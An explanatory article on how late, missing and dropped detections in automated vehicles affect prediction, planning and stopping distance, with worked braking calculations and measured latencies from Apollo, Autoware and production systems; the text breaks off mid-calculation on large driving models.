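# Late and missing detections in automated vehicles: effects on prediction, planning and safety

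## How does an automated vehicle get from a sensor reading to a braking decision?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The computer combines camera images, laser scans and radar returns into a running picture of where the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians are and how they are moving. It then picks a path that fits this picture. Measuring and computing take time, so the picture is always slightly out of date. It also sometimes leaves out someone who is there.

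Most of these faults do no harm. If the software fails to report a pedestrian in one camera image, it will usually report the same person in the next, perhaps a tenth of a second later, and in the meantime it can assume that the pedestrian has kept walking. Anyone who wants to put a driverless car on the road needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How far the safety case can rely on the software's predictions to cover a gap in detection depends a good deal on how the gap arose.

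### Following one pedestrian through the modules

Most driving software splits the job among modules, which are separate programs that send each other messages. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, publicly describes its system as perception, prediction and planning. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds sensing at the start and control at the end. Perception includes detection, sensor fusion and tracking. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb some way ahead of the car.

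A camera records a pedestrian as a patch of pixels. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a point cloud, in which each point is the location of a surface that reflected a pulse. Radar measures distance and speed. One camera image or one lidar sweep is called a frame, and a raw frame does not identify which pixels or points belong to a pedestrian. The amount of evidence for an object depends heavily on its distance. In a recording that Pham and colleagues reproduce, an approaching car accounts for 56 lidar points in one frame and 698 in a later one. A pedestrian is much smaller than a car and would generally account for fewer points at the same distance.

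The detector, normally a neural network, takes in a frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a type (such as "pedestrian"), a position and a size. Sensor fusion then combines the results from the different sensors, so that a camera box and a lidar box around the same person become one object. (Some designs merge the raw features before any boxes exist.) Fusion is complicated by timing, because a camera image and a lidar sweep may show different instants. It can also make one sensor's results wait for another's. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, fusion waits for the lidar result before it adds anything else, so the slow lidar detector delays the use of results from the fast camera detector.

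Detection locates the pedestrian only in the current frame. Tracking adds the past by matching each new box to a track, the system's running record of one object's identity, position, velocity and past positions. From the track, the prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The set-up in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) takes five seconds of past positions and outputs six seconds of future positions. A pedestrian with the same past positions may carry on across the road or step back, so a prediction model should output a set of possible paths with a probability for each, as *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) explains.

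The planner receives these paths, rules out motions of the car that could end in a collision, and chooses a trajectory, in this case one that slows the car. The brakes engage only after the controller has turned this trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

A real system is less linear than this. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) draw one configuration of Autoware, another open-source system, as a graph with parallel branches. A 100-millisecond timer triggers perception, a 30-millisecond timer triggers control, and a separate branch estimates the car's position under a 20-millisecond deadline. Control therefore issues about three commands for each perception update on the pedestrian.

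### Frame rate, throughput and latency

Frame rate is the number of frames a sensor delivers per second. Throughput is the number the software finishes per second, and latency is the time a single frame takes to pass through the software. Driving software can have high throughput even when its latency is long, just as a factory can turn out a car every minute although each car spends a day on the line.

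*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving computer built at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda for a production vehicle. The computer starts a new cycle every 100 milliseconds, but the planner's output arrives, on average, 296 milliseconds after the camera shutter, so the computer is processing about three frames at any moment. The latency budget, the longest delay the design allows, is 350 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about four metres in 296 milliseconds. By the time the next plan replaces the current one, the image behind the current plan is nearly 400 milliseconds old. The engineers measured these delays in stationary and defined scenarios, and they expect more variation in real traffic.

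Their timing also stops at the planner. Strictly, end-to-end latency is the time from a sensor measurement to the vehicle's physical response. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this definition by counting the whole delay from sensor input to actuator output. Published figures often cover less, so it helps to check where each measurement ends.

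Latency also depends on when the measurement starts. If a pedestrian steps out just after the shutter closes, the first image to show them comes a full cycle later, and that wait comes on top of the frame latency. *MVP* (Taranco and González, 2026) distinguishes frame latency, which is measured from the start of sensing, from "information-propagation latency", which is the time new scene content needs to reach an output. *COLA* (2023) likewise measures from the event, such as another car cutting in, to the driving decision. For safety, measuring from the event seems more appropriate, because the pedestrian keeps moving during the wait for the next image.

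If frames arrive faster than the software can process them and it queues them all, the queue grows and each result is older than the last. Taranco and González describe the standard remedy, which is to keep only the newest waiting frame and discard the older ones. This limits the age of the data but leaves gaps in the record. A frame that the software never processes, because the computer is still busy or the deadline has passed, is called a dropped frame. Pham and colleagues fed Apollo recorded lidar data at 20 frames per second, twice its default rate. Apollo's lidar detector needed an average of 116 milliseconds per frame, so it finished fewer than nine per second, and 52.7% of the frames went unprocessed.

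A system can process every frame and meet every deadline but return a list of bounding boxes that omits a pedestrian. A monitor that checks only timing would not detect this error.

### Five ways to lose a pedestrian

A late or missing detection can begin at the sensor. Low sun washes out a camera image, fog scatters laser light, and dirt covers a lens. Waymo (2026) mentions raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for conventional car cameras; its own cameras have built-in cleaning systems, and its vehicles also use lidar and radar for when a camera's view is limited. Radar in particular works in rain, fog and snow, but it can only partly make up for a camera's limited view because a radar return carries little of the shape information that distinguishes a person from a signpost.

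Even when the sensors work perfectly, they can miss a pedestrian who is behind a van, and this is common. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, and found that roughly 30% of road users were fully unobservable at each timestep, judged by the absence of any lidar or radar return from them. Some were out of range, but many were close to the car. A better detector would not recover them from that frame, because the frame contains no evidence of them.

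A missed detection occurs when the detector processes a frame but fails to report an object that is present. In the clearest case, a pedestrian is visible in the image, perhaps small or hard to distinguish from a parked car, but the detector outputs no box for them. Detectors usually give each candidate box a confidence score and discard those below a threshold, so a pedestrian who scores close to the threshold can be detected in one frame and missed in the next.

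When a frame is dropped, the vehicle loses its detections of everyone in that frame at once. Pham and colleagues found that detection in both Apollo and Autoware took longer when there were more objects to detect, so frames are more likely to be dropped on a crowded street, where each one contains more people. Yano and Azumi conclude more generally that running times vary too much with the scene and the hardware to rule out rare deadline misses.

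Finally, tracking can lose its record of a pedestrian whom the detector has already found many times. Trackers differ in how long they keep a track without new detections. In the version of Autoware that Pham and colleagues ran in a simulator, an object that went undetected for more than a second counted as "disappeared", and when it came back the system treated it as new, with no past positions. Adding four vehicles to a lane-change scene slowed the detector and raised the share of frames taking over 100 milliseconds from 13.8% to 23%. The detector was as accurate as before, but the slowdown caused some vehicles to lose their histories, so their predicted paths were poor even after they were detected again. The planner replanned repeatedly, and the car stopped and never made its lane change.

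A dropout is a run of consecutive frames with no report of the object, whatever the cause. During a dropout, the prediction module receives a track without new points, which mostly doesn't show why they are missing. The cause still matters because it affects the length of the gap. A single dropped frame leaves a gap of a tenth of a second, while a parked van may block the view of a pedestrian for several seconds. If the detector has never reported the pedestrian, there is no track for the prediction module to extend.

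### Stale observations and sparse histories

Stale data and sparse data are different problems, though people often talk about them as if they were one. An observation is stale when its newest data point is already old when it is used. A history is sparse when it has few points, or gaps between them, even if the newest point is recent. The timelines below show the last second of a pedestrian's track. Each x marks a recorded position, and the right-hand end is the present.

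```
seconds     -1.0  -0.9  -0.8  -0.7  -0.6  -0.5  -0.4  -0.3  -0.2  -0.1   0.0
stale         x     x     x     x     x     x     x     x     .     .     .
sparse        x     .     .     .     .     x     .     .     .     .     x
```

The two records also lead to different errors. Suppose the pedestrian was walking at 1.4 metres per second and stopped abruptly 0.2 seconds ago. The stale record shows only steady walking. Software that accounts for the age of its data can project the last position forward by 0.3 seconds, but it will place the pedestrian 28 centimetres too far along and still moving at full speed. The sparse record has the correct present position but gives the wrong speed. Its last two points are half a second and 42 centimetres apart, which gives 0.84 metres per second for someone who is standing still.

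Both faults are nearly harmless when motion is steady, and extrapolation handles them well. Saito and colleagues routinely extrapolate late results from secondary sensors, at constant velocity, to the time of the main camera's exposure. The faults do harm when the motion changes, because a stale record cannot include a change that happened after its last point.

A dropout causes both conditions, one after the other. While it lasts, the track's newest point gets older with every frame. If the tracker has kept the track when the detector reports the pedestrian again, the track is current but has a gap.

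Experiments do not always cover both sparse and stale data. Gadzhiev and Morochko thin a five-second history from 50 points to 25, 10 and 5, always keeping the newest point, at time zero. This isolates the effect of sparseness, but it does not test what happens when the newest point is late. Staleness on its own is easy to find on the road. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla. The car travelled a median of about four metres between the capture of the last image that the model Astra received and the acceptance of Astra's command.

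### When one network replaces the chain

Saito and colleagues call end-to-end driving the dominant direction in research. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) describes its pure form, in which a single neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs control commands. ("End-to-end" here does not refer to latency.) The approach is attractive because hand-written messages between modules discard information. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a record that holds a vehicle's type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on. Such a record has no field for a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, so that information never reaches the planner.

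Deployed systems tend to mix the two approaches. The model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) passes learned representations between its parts, which can all be trained together, but it also keeps explicit objects, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. The Honda computer runs a modular path and an end-to-end path in the same cycle. In normal operation, the car follows the output of the end-to-end path, while the modular path checks whether that output keeps to the route and the traffic rules.

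Delay remains even when the modules are merged. In the tests reported in *SWIFT* (2026), each decision uses the images available when the computation starts, and the simulated car keeps following earlier commands until the new one is ready. Merged models can also lose track of a hidden pedestrian. Papais and colleagues show a case in which existing end-to-end models drop a pedestrian near a crosswalk from their internal picture when the person passes out of view, much as a tracker deletes a track. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, distinguish a "sensing gap", where the sensors never captured the information, from a "latency gap", where the output comes too late for the control loop. They argue that further training on local data cannot close either gap.

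Whether a test reveals such problems depends on its type. An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data, so its output doesn't affect what comes next. A model that takes a full second to process each frame may lose no points, because the recording can be paused until it finishes. In a closed-loop test, the system drives and the simulated or real world responds. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) notes that the software must interact continuously with other traffic and update its decisions as the scene evolves. A late decision therefore affects what happens next. Huang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on a full-scale vehicle. The two candidate models with the highest benchmark scores were too slow on the car's own computer, and neither completed a trip. Another model had improved on recorded data after extra training, but the closed-loop check still prevented its release.

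## How much safety margin does a delay use up?

While the software processes the first image of a pedestrian, the car keeps moving at the same speed. A delay therefore reduces the distance left for stopping, and basic physics is enough to calculate by how much.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when a pedestrian comes into view at a distance D straight ahead. For a time t the car does not react, and it covers v·t metres. Then the brakes slow it at a constant rate a. The speed falls evenly from v to zero over v/a seconds, so the average speed during braking is v/2 and the braking distance is v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is:

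```
d = v·t + v²/(2a)
```

The car stops in time if d is no greater than D. The time t runs from when the pedestrian comes into view until the brakes take hold, so it includes the wait for the first image.

A car travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph, or 64 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 22.9 metres to stop. That is hard braking, a little below the maximum of 7.5 m/s² used in *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), which proposes scoring detectors by collision risk. If a pedestrian is 30 metres away, 7.1 metres remain, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds at full speed. With a total delay of 0.4 seconds, the car would therefore only just stop before hitting the pedestrian.

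When the gap is too short, the same reasoning gives the speed at impact. The car has D − v·t metres left when braking begins, and braking over a distance x reduces the square of the speed by 2ax:

```
impact speed = √(v² − 2a(D − v·t))
```

Now add a half-second dropout before the car reacts. The delay grows to 0.9 seconds, the car covers 16.1 metres before it brakes, and it hits the pedestrian at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. (If v·t is greater than D, the car arrives before it has braked at all.)

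Impact speed rises fastest just after the delay passes the limit. A delay that exceeds the limit by Δt leaves the car v·Δt metres short of the distance it needs to stop, so the impact speed is √(2a·v·Δt). In the example, a delay 0.1 s over the limit leads to an impact at 5 m/s, and a further 0.4 s adds only about 6 m/s. A single late frame can therefore cause a substantial impact if the design sits exactly at its limit.

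For simplicity, the model assumes that the pedestrian stays in the car's path, that the car cannot swerve, and that the brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take time to build up force. If the force rises evenly over a short period, the effect is nearly the same as adding half that period to t.

### What goes into the delay

*COLA* breaks the time from an event to the driving decision into three parts: the wait for the next sensor frame, the running times of the modules, and stalls while a frame waits for earlier work to finish. The command must then reach the brakes. *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, by Yu, Hu and colleagues, describes low-speed shuttles in which this takes about 1 millisecond on the vehicle's data bus and another 19 milliseconds before the mechanical parts start to react. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*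 (2021) cites a much longer 200 milliseconds for the braking step of an automatic system at 120 km/h, though part of the difference may come from where each measurement ends.

Tasks inside the computer that run on their own timers may also have to wait for new data. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, approximate the worst-case delay for a chain of such tasks as twice the sum of their periods, because each task may wait one period for its input and take another to process it. By that rule, a chain of four tasks that each run every 100 milliseconds could take up to 0.8 seconds.

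Confirming a detection also takes time. Detectors sometimes report objects that are not there, and a car that braked hard for every false detection would endanger the traffic behind it. Many systems therefore wait for several matching detections before they act. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for working out how often each camera's images need processing, assumes that confirmation takes five frames. *TAPAS* (2026) gives 10 frames per second as the typical rate for perception. At that rate, five frames take half a second, which is more than the whole allowance in the pedestrian example.

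As an illustration, the 0.4 seconds could consist of 0.1 for the longest wait for a frame, 0.15 for processing, 0.1 for confirmation by a second frame and 0.05 for the brakes. Suppose the detector then misses the pedestrian in the first k frames. At f frames per second, the frames are 1/f seconds apart, so the first detection, and everything that depends on it, comes k/f seconds later. The half-second dropout is five missed frames at 10 per second. A dropped frame adds the same delay as a missed detection. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give 1.79 metres as the distance lost to each 100 milliseconds of delay at this speed. A single miss can also add more than one frame of delay. If the system requires two detections in a row and the detector misses the second, the count starts again and the delay grows by two frames.

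Distance can also be measured as the number of frames in which the car has a chance to detect an object. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car approaching a stationary object. At v metres per second and f frames per second, the car travels v/f metres between frames, so a fixed number of frames fit into the distance before the last possible braking point. In the pedestrian example, about two frames remain after subtracting the 0.2 seconds taken by processing and the brakes. At 30 mph, ten would remain.

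The sensor data in successive frames are not independent. A dark coat against a dark hedge will be just as hard to detect a tenth of a second later. Multiplying the probabilities of a miss in each frame would ignore this. If a detector missed a tenth of frames at random, it would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion tries. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume a worst case, in which the chance of missing the object in every frame is as high as the chance of missing it in the most reliable frame.

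All of these parts vary, so engineers have to choose which value of t to use in the formula. Yano and Azumi consider a fixed worst-case running time overly pessimistic and the average unsafe. They prefer to state the probability that the delay exceeds a given value, so that engineers can match it to the failure rate acceptable under the safety goal.

### Speed and braking strength

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a small change in speed has a large effect on how late a detection can be and still leave the car room to stop. In the table, the pedestrian is always 30 metres away.

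| Speed | Braking | Braking distance | Longest delay that allows a stop | Impact speed after 0.4 s | Impact speed after 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 7 m/s² | 12.8 m | 1.28 s | stops | stops |
| 15.6 m/s (35 mph) | 7 m/s² | 17.4 m | 0.81 s | stops | 4.5 m/s |
| 17.9 m/s (40 mph) | 7 m/s² | 22.9 m | 0.40 s | just stops | 11.2 m/s |
| 20.1 m/s (45 mph) | 7 m/s² | 28.9 m | 0.06 s | 9.8 m/s | 15.4 m/s |
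| 17.9 m/s (40 mph) | 5 m/s² | 32.0 m | none | 9.6 m/s | 13.5 m/s |
| 17.9 m/s (40 mph) | 8 m/s² | 20.0 m | 0.56 s | stops | 9.9 m/s |

Slowing from 40 to 35 mph doubles the tolerable delay. At 45 mph almost no delay is tolerable, and above about 46 mph even a car that reacted instantly would hit the pedestrian. A collision is also unavoidable at 40 mph if a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s². Computing speed determines whether the car hits the pedestrian only in a fairly narrow band of cases. In easier cases there is time to spare, and in harder ones no computer is fast enough to prevent the collision, although a faster one still makes it less severe.

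The same pattern holds at lower speeds, over shorter distances. The shuttles of Yu and colleagues travel at 5.6 m/s and, braking at 4 m/s², need 4 metres to stop once the brakes are applied. With their average computing delay, they can stop for an object 5 metres away, but in their slowest computing cycles they need 8.3 metres.

### The gap to the car in front

Following another car is easier in one respect, because the car in front also needs distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this into a rule for the safe following distance. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving that they developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their worst case runs as follows. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. For a response time ρ the rear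 car does not brake and may even accelerate. After that, it brakes with at least a set minimum strength until it stands still. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's total travel minus the front car's braking distance:

```
gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)
```

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_acc is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is its weakest permitted braking, and b_max is the front car's strongest assumed braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. If the obstacle in front is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance above.

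*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that the rule includes an acceleration term because it places no demands on the car's behaviour during the response time, and full acceleration is the worst thing the car could be doing. Few people would speed up towards a braking car, but an automated vehicle could realistically do so, because it follows its old plan until a new one arrives, and the old plan may involve speeding up. If the car in the pedestrian example were accelerating at 2 m/s² during its 0.4 seconds, it would need 32.3 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s.

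A longer response time therefore widens the required gap by more than speed times the added time. The rear car covers more ground before it brakes, and it also starts braking from a higher speed. Suppose both cars are travelling at 17.9 m/s, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time, then brakes at no less than 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at no more than 7 m/s² (again, values picked for illustration). The required gap is 19.4 metres with a response time of 0.4 seconds and 32.8 metres with 0.9 seconds. The extra half second adds 13.4 metres, compared with 9 in the simple stopping formula.

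Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the parameters, because each one involves a tradeoff between caution and practical driving. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They expect a robotic car to have a shorter ρ than a human driver, which would permit closer following. But ρ is the maximum response time, measured from the moment the danger arises, so it must include delays from missed detections as well as slow processing. The formula can support a safety case only if the whole response stays within the assumed value.

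### How late may perception be?

Rearranging the stopping formula gives the longest tolerable delay in a given scene:

```
t_max = D/v − v/(2a)
```

The longest delay that still lets the car stop before reaching a pedestrian is the time it would take to reach the pedestrian at its present speed, minus half the time it needs to brake to a stop. Both times change from moment to moment, so this limit does too.

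*COLA* estimated the longest delay a car could tolerate in four scenes by delaying the control command a little more each time until the car crashed. A car following another with a 10-metre gap could tolerate 622 milliseconds at 20 km/h and 411 at 35 km/h. When another vehicle cut in 4.7 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 km/h, the limit was 236 milliseconds. It was 160 when the hazard emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 metres away. The Honda computer's latency budget of 350 milliseconds would be too long for the last two scenes, even though it covers only the steps up to the planner. A budget short enough for the last scene would require the system to respond nearly four times as fast as the first scene needs.

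A deadline that is stricter than necessary wastes energy and computing power. Yi and colleagues lengthened the deadline as the vehicle slowed, so that the vehicle never travelled more than a fixed distance between sensing and acting. In simulations with recorded driving, this cut average processor energy by up to 46.4% compared with a fixed deadline set for the top speed. *TAPAS* also found lower energy use on a recorded drive when the frame rate was adjusted to the complexity of the scene.

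*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes more than 200 hours of driving by test vehicles of the robotaxi company Pony.ai. For each moment, the study used the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model to derive a window within which the computer had to respond. Most emergencies occurred when the computer overran this window, while responding faster within it added little safety. The paper's proposed safety score therefore penalizes overruns more than it rewards finishing early. When lidar processing took longer than the 100 milliseconds between sweeps, it also delayed the following frames, and the total response time rose more steeply.

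A faster detector can even reduce safety, because D, which the formula treats as given, depends on the detector. In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) compared a slow, accurate detector that could pick out a pedestrian 72 metres away with a faster one that could do so only at 40 metres. At 17 m/s, a car with the fast detector needs 43 metres to stop, so only the slow detector is safe. In one of their simulations, a person stepped out from behind a truck 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s, and the car had to swerve. At the fastest setting, with a 125-millisecond response, the car hit the person because its detector first reported them at 12 metres. It avoided the collision at a 200-millisecond setting, but at still slower settings it hit the person, and the impact speed rose with the delay.

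Gog and colleagues then let the deadline vary with the car's speed and its distance from others, switching detectors to match. Over 50 kilometres of deliberately difficult simulated driving, the car had 25 collisions, compared with 34 with the best fixed deadline and 78 when the modules ran at fixed intervals based on worst-case running times. The comparison with the best fixed deadline is more informative because it isolates the benefit of adapting to the scene. Twenty-five collisions in 50 kilometres is still a great many, so the result is evidence about how to schedule the work but little evidence of how safe such a car would be.

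### A frame rate for each camera

*Zhuyi* applies the same idea to individual cameras. For each nearby road user, the method takes the predicted path and first tests a latency of one second. It assumes that the car keeps its current acceleration until it has processed and confirmed the detection, and then brakes hard. If the car would come too close or still be going too fast, the method shortens the latency in steps of about 33 milliseconds until the car is safe. A camera's latency limit is the shortest latency found for any road user in its view, and its required frame rate is one divided by that limit.

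Confirmation makes the requirement much stricter. The method adds five times the difference between the latency under test and the system's current latency to the reaction time. It also allows the car only nine-tenths of the available distance. In the pedestrian example, that leaves 27 metres and, with braking at 7 m/s², a reaction time of 0.23 seconds. If the system currently takes 33 milliseconds per frame, the tolerable latency is about 66 milliseconds, or 15 frames per second. At 4.9 m/s², the minimum braking rate that Hsiao and colleagues use, no frame rate would be enough.

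Most of the scenes tested in *Zhuyi* were less demanding. The paper ran NVIDIA's driving software through nine simulated scenarios at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames per second to find the lowest rate that avoided a collision. One frame per second was enough in five scenarios. In the hardest, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, which required six frames per second at 40 mph but only two at 20 mph. *Zhuyi*'s estimates stayed above the necessary rate every time, yet the three cameras together never required more than 36% of the frames that a system running at 30 per second would process. In the hardest scenario, the front camera could at times tolerate a delay of only 167 milliseconds, while the side cameras could tolerate 500 or more. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) similarly concludes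 that the computer need not process every camera frame, because consecutive images at 30 frames per second are so alike.

These savings may not fully carry over to practice. *Zhuyi* treats the frame rate as one divided by the latency, which does not hold for a computer that works on several frames at once. The Honda computer, for instance, could meet a required rate of six frames per second and still exceed the 167-millisecond latency limit from which that rate was calculated. On the road, the method must also rely on the vehicle's own predictions. When Hsiao and colleagues ran it that way, its estimates differed from those based on the true paths, mainly because of the predicted motion.

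The method also considers only road users the system has already detected, and the paper leaves hidden and not-yet-detected ones to future work. A side camera with nobody in view may therefore drop to one frame per second. A pedestrian who then steps out could go unseen for up to a second, during which a car at 17.9 m/s travels almost 18 metres.

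## How long do real systems take?

Papers on driving computers often quote a latency budget of 100 milliseconds, whatever the speed or scene. The tolerable delay depends on both, so stopping distances alone would not give that one number. Few of the systems researchers have timed finish every cycle within 100 milliseconds.

### Where the 100-millisecond budget comes from

In 2018, *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, concluded that official performance requirements were still largely undefined, so the team derived one from human drivers. A driver's fastest possible action takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, and an automated car should react faster than a person. They therefore required the computer to process the traffic within 100 milliseconds, at least ten times a second. Specifications from Mobileye and from Udacity, an online school that built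 a self-driving car, were consistent with this requirement.

This is a fairly weak safety argument. The same paper gives a reaction time of 600 milliseconds for drivers who expect a possible interruption and 850 for those who don't. A computer that took 300 milliseconds would still be faster than both. The comparison makes 100 milliseconds a cautious target, but it does not show that a slower system is unsafe.

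One hundred milliseconds is also Waymo's example of the time a lidar needs for one full rotation. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) base the 100-millisecond budget in *Can the Cloud Drive?* on a planner that runs at 10 hertz, or ten times a second, reasoning that a decision must arrive in time to steer the car within the current cycle. But a 10-hertz planner can have a latency much longer than 100 milliseconds, as the Honda computer shows.

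Lin and colleagues also tested their budget on a system they built from leading published algorithms and ran on recorded drives. On ordinary processors alone, the object detector averaged more than seven seconds per image. On a graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations in parallel, it took 11 milliseconds.

Average latency can hide long delays. One of their configurations ran detection and tracking on GPUs and computed the car's position on an ordinary processor. Positioning took 41 milliseconds on average, well within the budget, but one frame in 10,000 took longer than 294 milliseconds (the 99.99th percentile). At ten frames per second, a car processes 10,000 frames in about 17 minutes, so a fleet would meet such delays throughout the day. Lin and colleagues therefore judge a system by its tail latency, the time its slowest cycles take.

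Their fastest combination of GPUs and custom chips brought the 99.99th-percentile latency of the whole chain down to 16 milliseconds. Some of the custom-chip times were estimates from published designs and simulation, and each camera had its own copy of the computing hardware. When they raised the image resolution from Full HD to Quad HD, none of the configurations met the budget.

### What makes some frames slow

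Measurements from a fleet on public roads give a better idea of how computing time is divided. For *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recorded the running time of every software module, frame by frame, in Pony.ai's Level 4 test vehicles, which drive themselves within set conditions without relying on a human driver. The recordings cover three months and about 2,000 miles. Lidar perception took 65% of the computing time, other perception 9%, planning and control 23%, and localization, which finds the car's position on the map, 3%. Several times, the car had to brake hard because lidar perception was late.

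Lidar perception slowed when obstacles were close to the car, and more so when they were close together. Nearby and closely packed obstacles reflect more laser pulses, which gives the software more points to process. Processing time also correlated strongly with obstacles towards the far left and right of the area ahead, which the paper attributes to cross traffic at busy intersections. Lidar perception therefore tends to be slowest in crowded scenes, where the car often has the least room to stop.

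The late frames also came in clusters. Lidar perception either overran its 100-millisecond interval a few times by accident or kept overrunning it for more than 100 frames in a row, over ten seconds of driving. A percentile doesn't show which of these happened. In an hour at ten frames per second, the slowest 1% is 360 frames. If they were scattered, each would be a brief lapse, but if they were consecutive, perception would be late for 36 seconds straight, perhaps all at one intersection.

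*COLA* looked for the causes inside the software. It studies Level 4 systems, but its measurements come from a laboratory computer running Apollo and Autoware in simulated traffic. Apollo took 74 milliseconds on average to get from lidar data to a control command, and 203 at worst. Autoware took 102 on average and 210 at worst. The neural networks' processing times were fairly steady, while those of the steps around them varied more. In heavy traffic, prediction took about 1.5 times as long and planning about 1.8 times as long. Programs also competed for memory and the GPU. One kind of data transfer to the GPU averaged under half a millisecond but took 19 milliseconds at worst.

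Part of Apollo's delay comes from its design. The detector outputs results only after it has processed every object in the frame, so the detection of a pedestrian directly ahead may be delayed by the processing of a parked car off to the side. A safety check that runs when one of the networks has low confidence in its output can add another 28 milliseconds. *COLA* cut Apollo's worst-case delay to 124 milliseconds and its average to 52 milliseconds through changes mostly to the scheduling.

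The spread can be wider on real vehicles. The computing delay on Yu and colleagues' low-speed shuttles averaged 164 milliseconds and reached 740 milliseconds in the slow cases.

### Half a second in Autoware

He and Shi timed a newer version, Autoware.Universe, on a full-size automated vehicle with one lidar and seven cameras. It took 522 milliseconds on average to get from perception to a driving decision, and the slowest 1% of cycles took more than 1,037 milliseconds. These times exclude sensor data capture and brake response. Even the fastest recorded cycle took 320 milliseconds, more than three times the 100-millisecond budget.

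Passing messages between modules took 369 of the 522 milliseconds. The planning stage took 119 milliseconds on average, of which the planning itself took only about 7.

Autoware's modules communicate through middleware, software that carries data between programs. To send a lidar sweep, the middleware converts it to a standard format, packs it into a string of bytes, copies it, unpacks it and converts it to the receiving algorithm's format. He and Shi replaced these steps with a block of shared memory. The sending program writes the new sweep into one half of the block while the receivers read the previous one from the other half, and then the halves swap roles. New data overwrite old data, so a receiver that falls behind skips frames.

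They calculate that the new middleware would cut the average to 290 milliseconds, which would save about four metres at 40 mph. They converted only the localization module on the car, and its output rose from 7.5 to 9.5 updates per second, close to the lidar's own rate. They estimated the rest from the measured delay of each link.

The projection may be optimistic. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) measured an average of 195 milliseconds for Autoware, including 134 milliseconds in which data waited for a module's timer to fire. Faster copying does not shorten that wait, so if the 369 milliseconds includes similar waits, new middleware would save less time than projected. *COLA* found that message overhead in Apollo was negligible, so the problem seems limited to particular middleware on particular computers.

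The container study also shows that the longest delays can shrink far more than the average. Packaging Autoware in a container, which isolates it from other software on the machine, cut the average delay by 8% but the 99th percentile by 42%, from 516 to 301 milliseconds. The longest delay fell from 1,438 to 554 milliseconds.

### Large driving models

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that take in camera images, often write out reasoning in words, and produce a path for the car. They may handle unusual situations better, but each decision requires far more computation.

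*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with ten billion parameters, needed 717 milliseconds per decision on a high-end workstation GPU. Writing the reasoning took 272 milliseconds, although it was only about 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Turning the result into a path took another 114 milliseconds, because the model starts from random noise and refines it in eight passes. Most of the remaining time was spent processing the images and other input.

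Much of this work is repeated from one cycle to the next, because the model processes the last four frames from each camera and only one of them is new. Li and colleagues reused the earlier results, had a small network draft the reasoning and the large one check it, skipped half of the refinement passes and stored most of the model's numbers at lower precision. Together with more efficient GPU code, these changes cut the delay to 151 milliseconds. The average error of the best of six proposed paths grew by about 8 centimetres.

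There is a physical reason why these models are slow. To produce each token, the GPU must read the model's parameters from memory again. Parsa and colleagues calculate the cost for an Alpamayo model with 16 reasoning tokens, which require 15.6 gigabytes of reading each, and 17 steps for the path, at 22.9 gigabytes each. A data-centre GPU from 2025 can sustain about 5,600 gigabytes per second:

```
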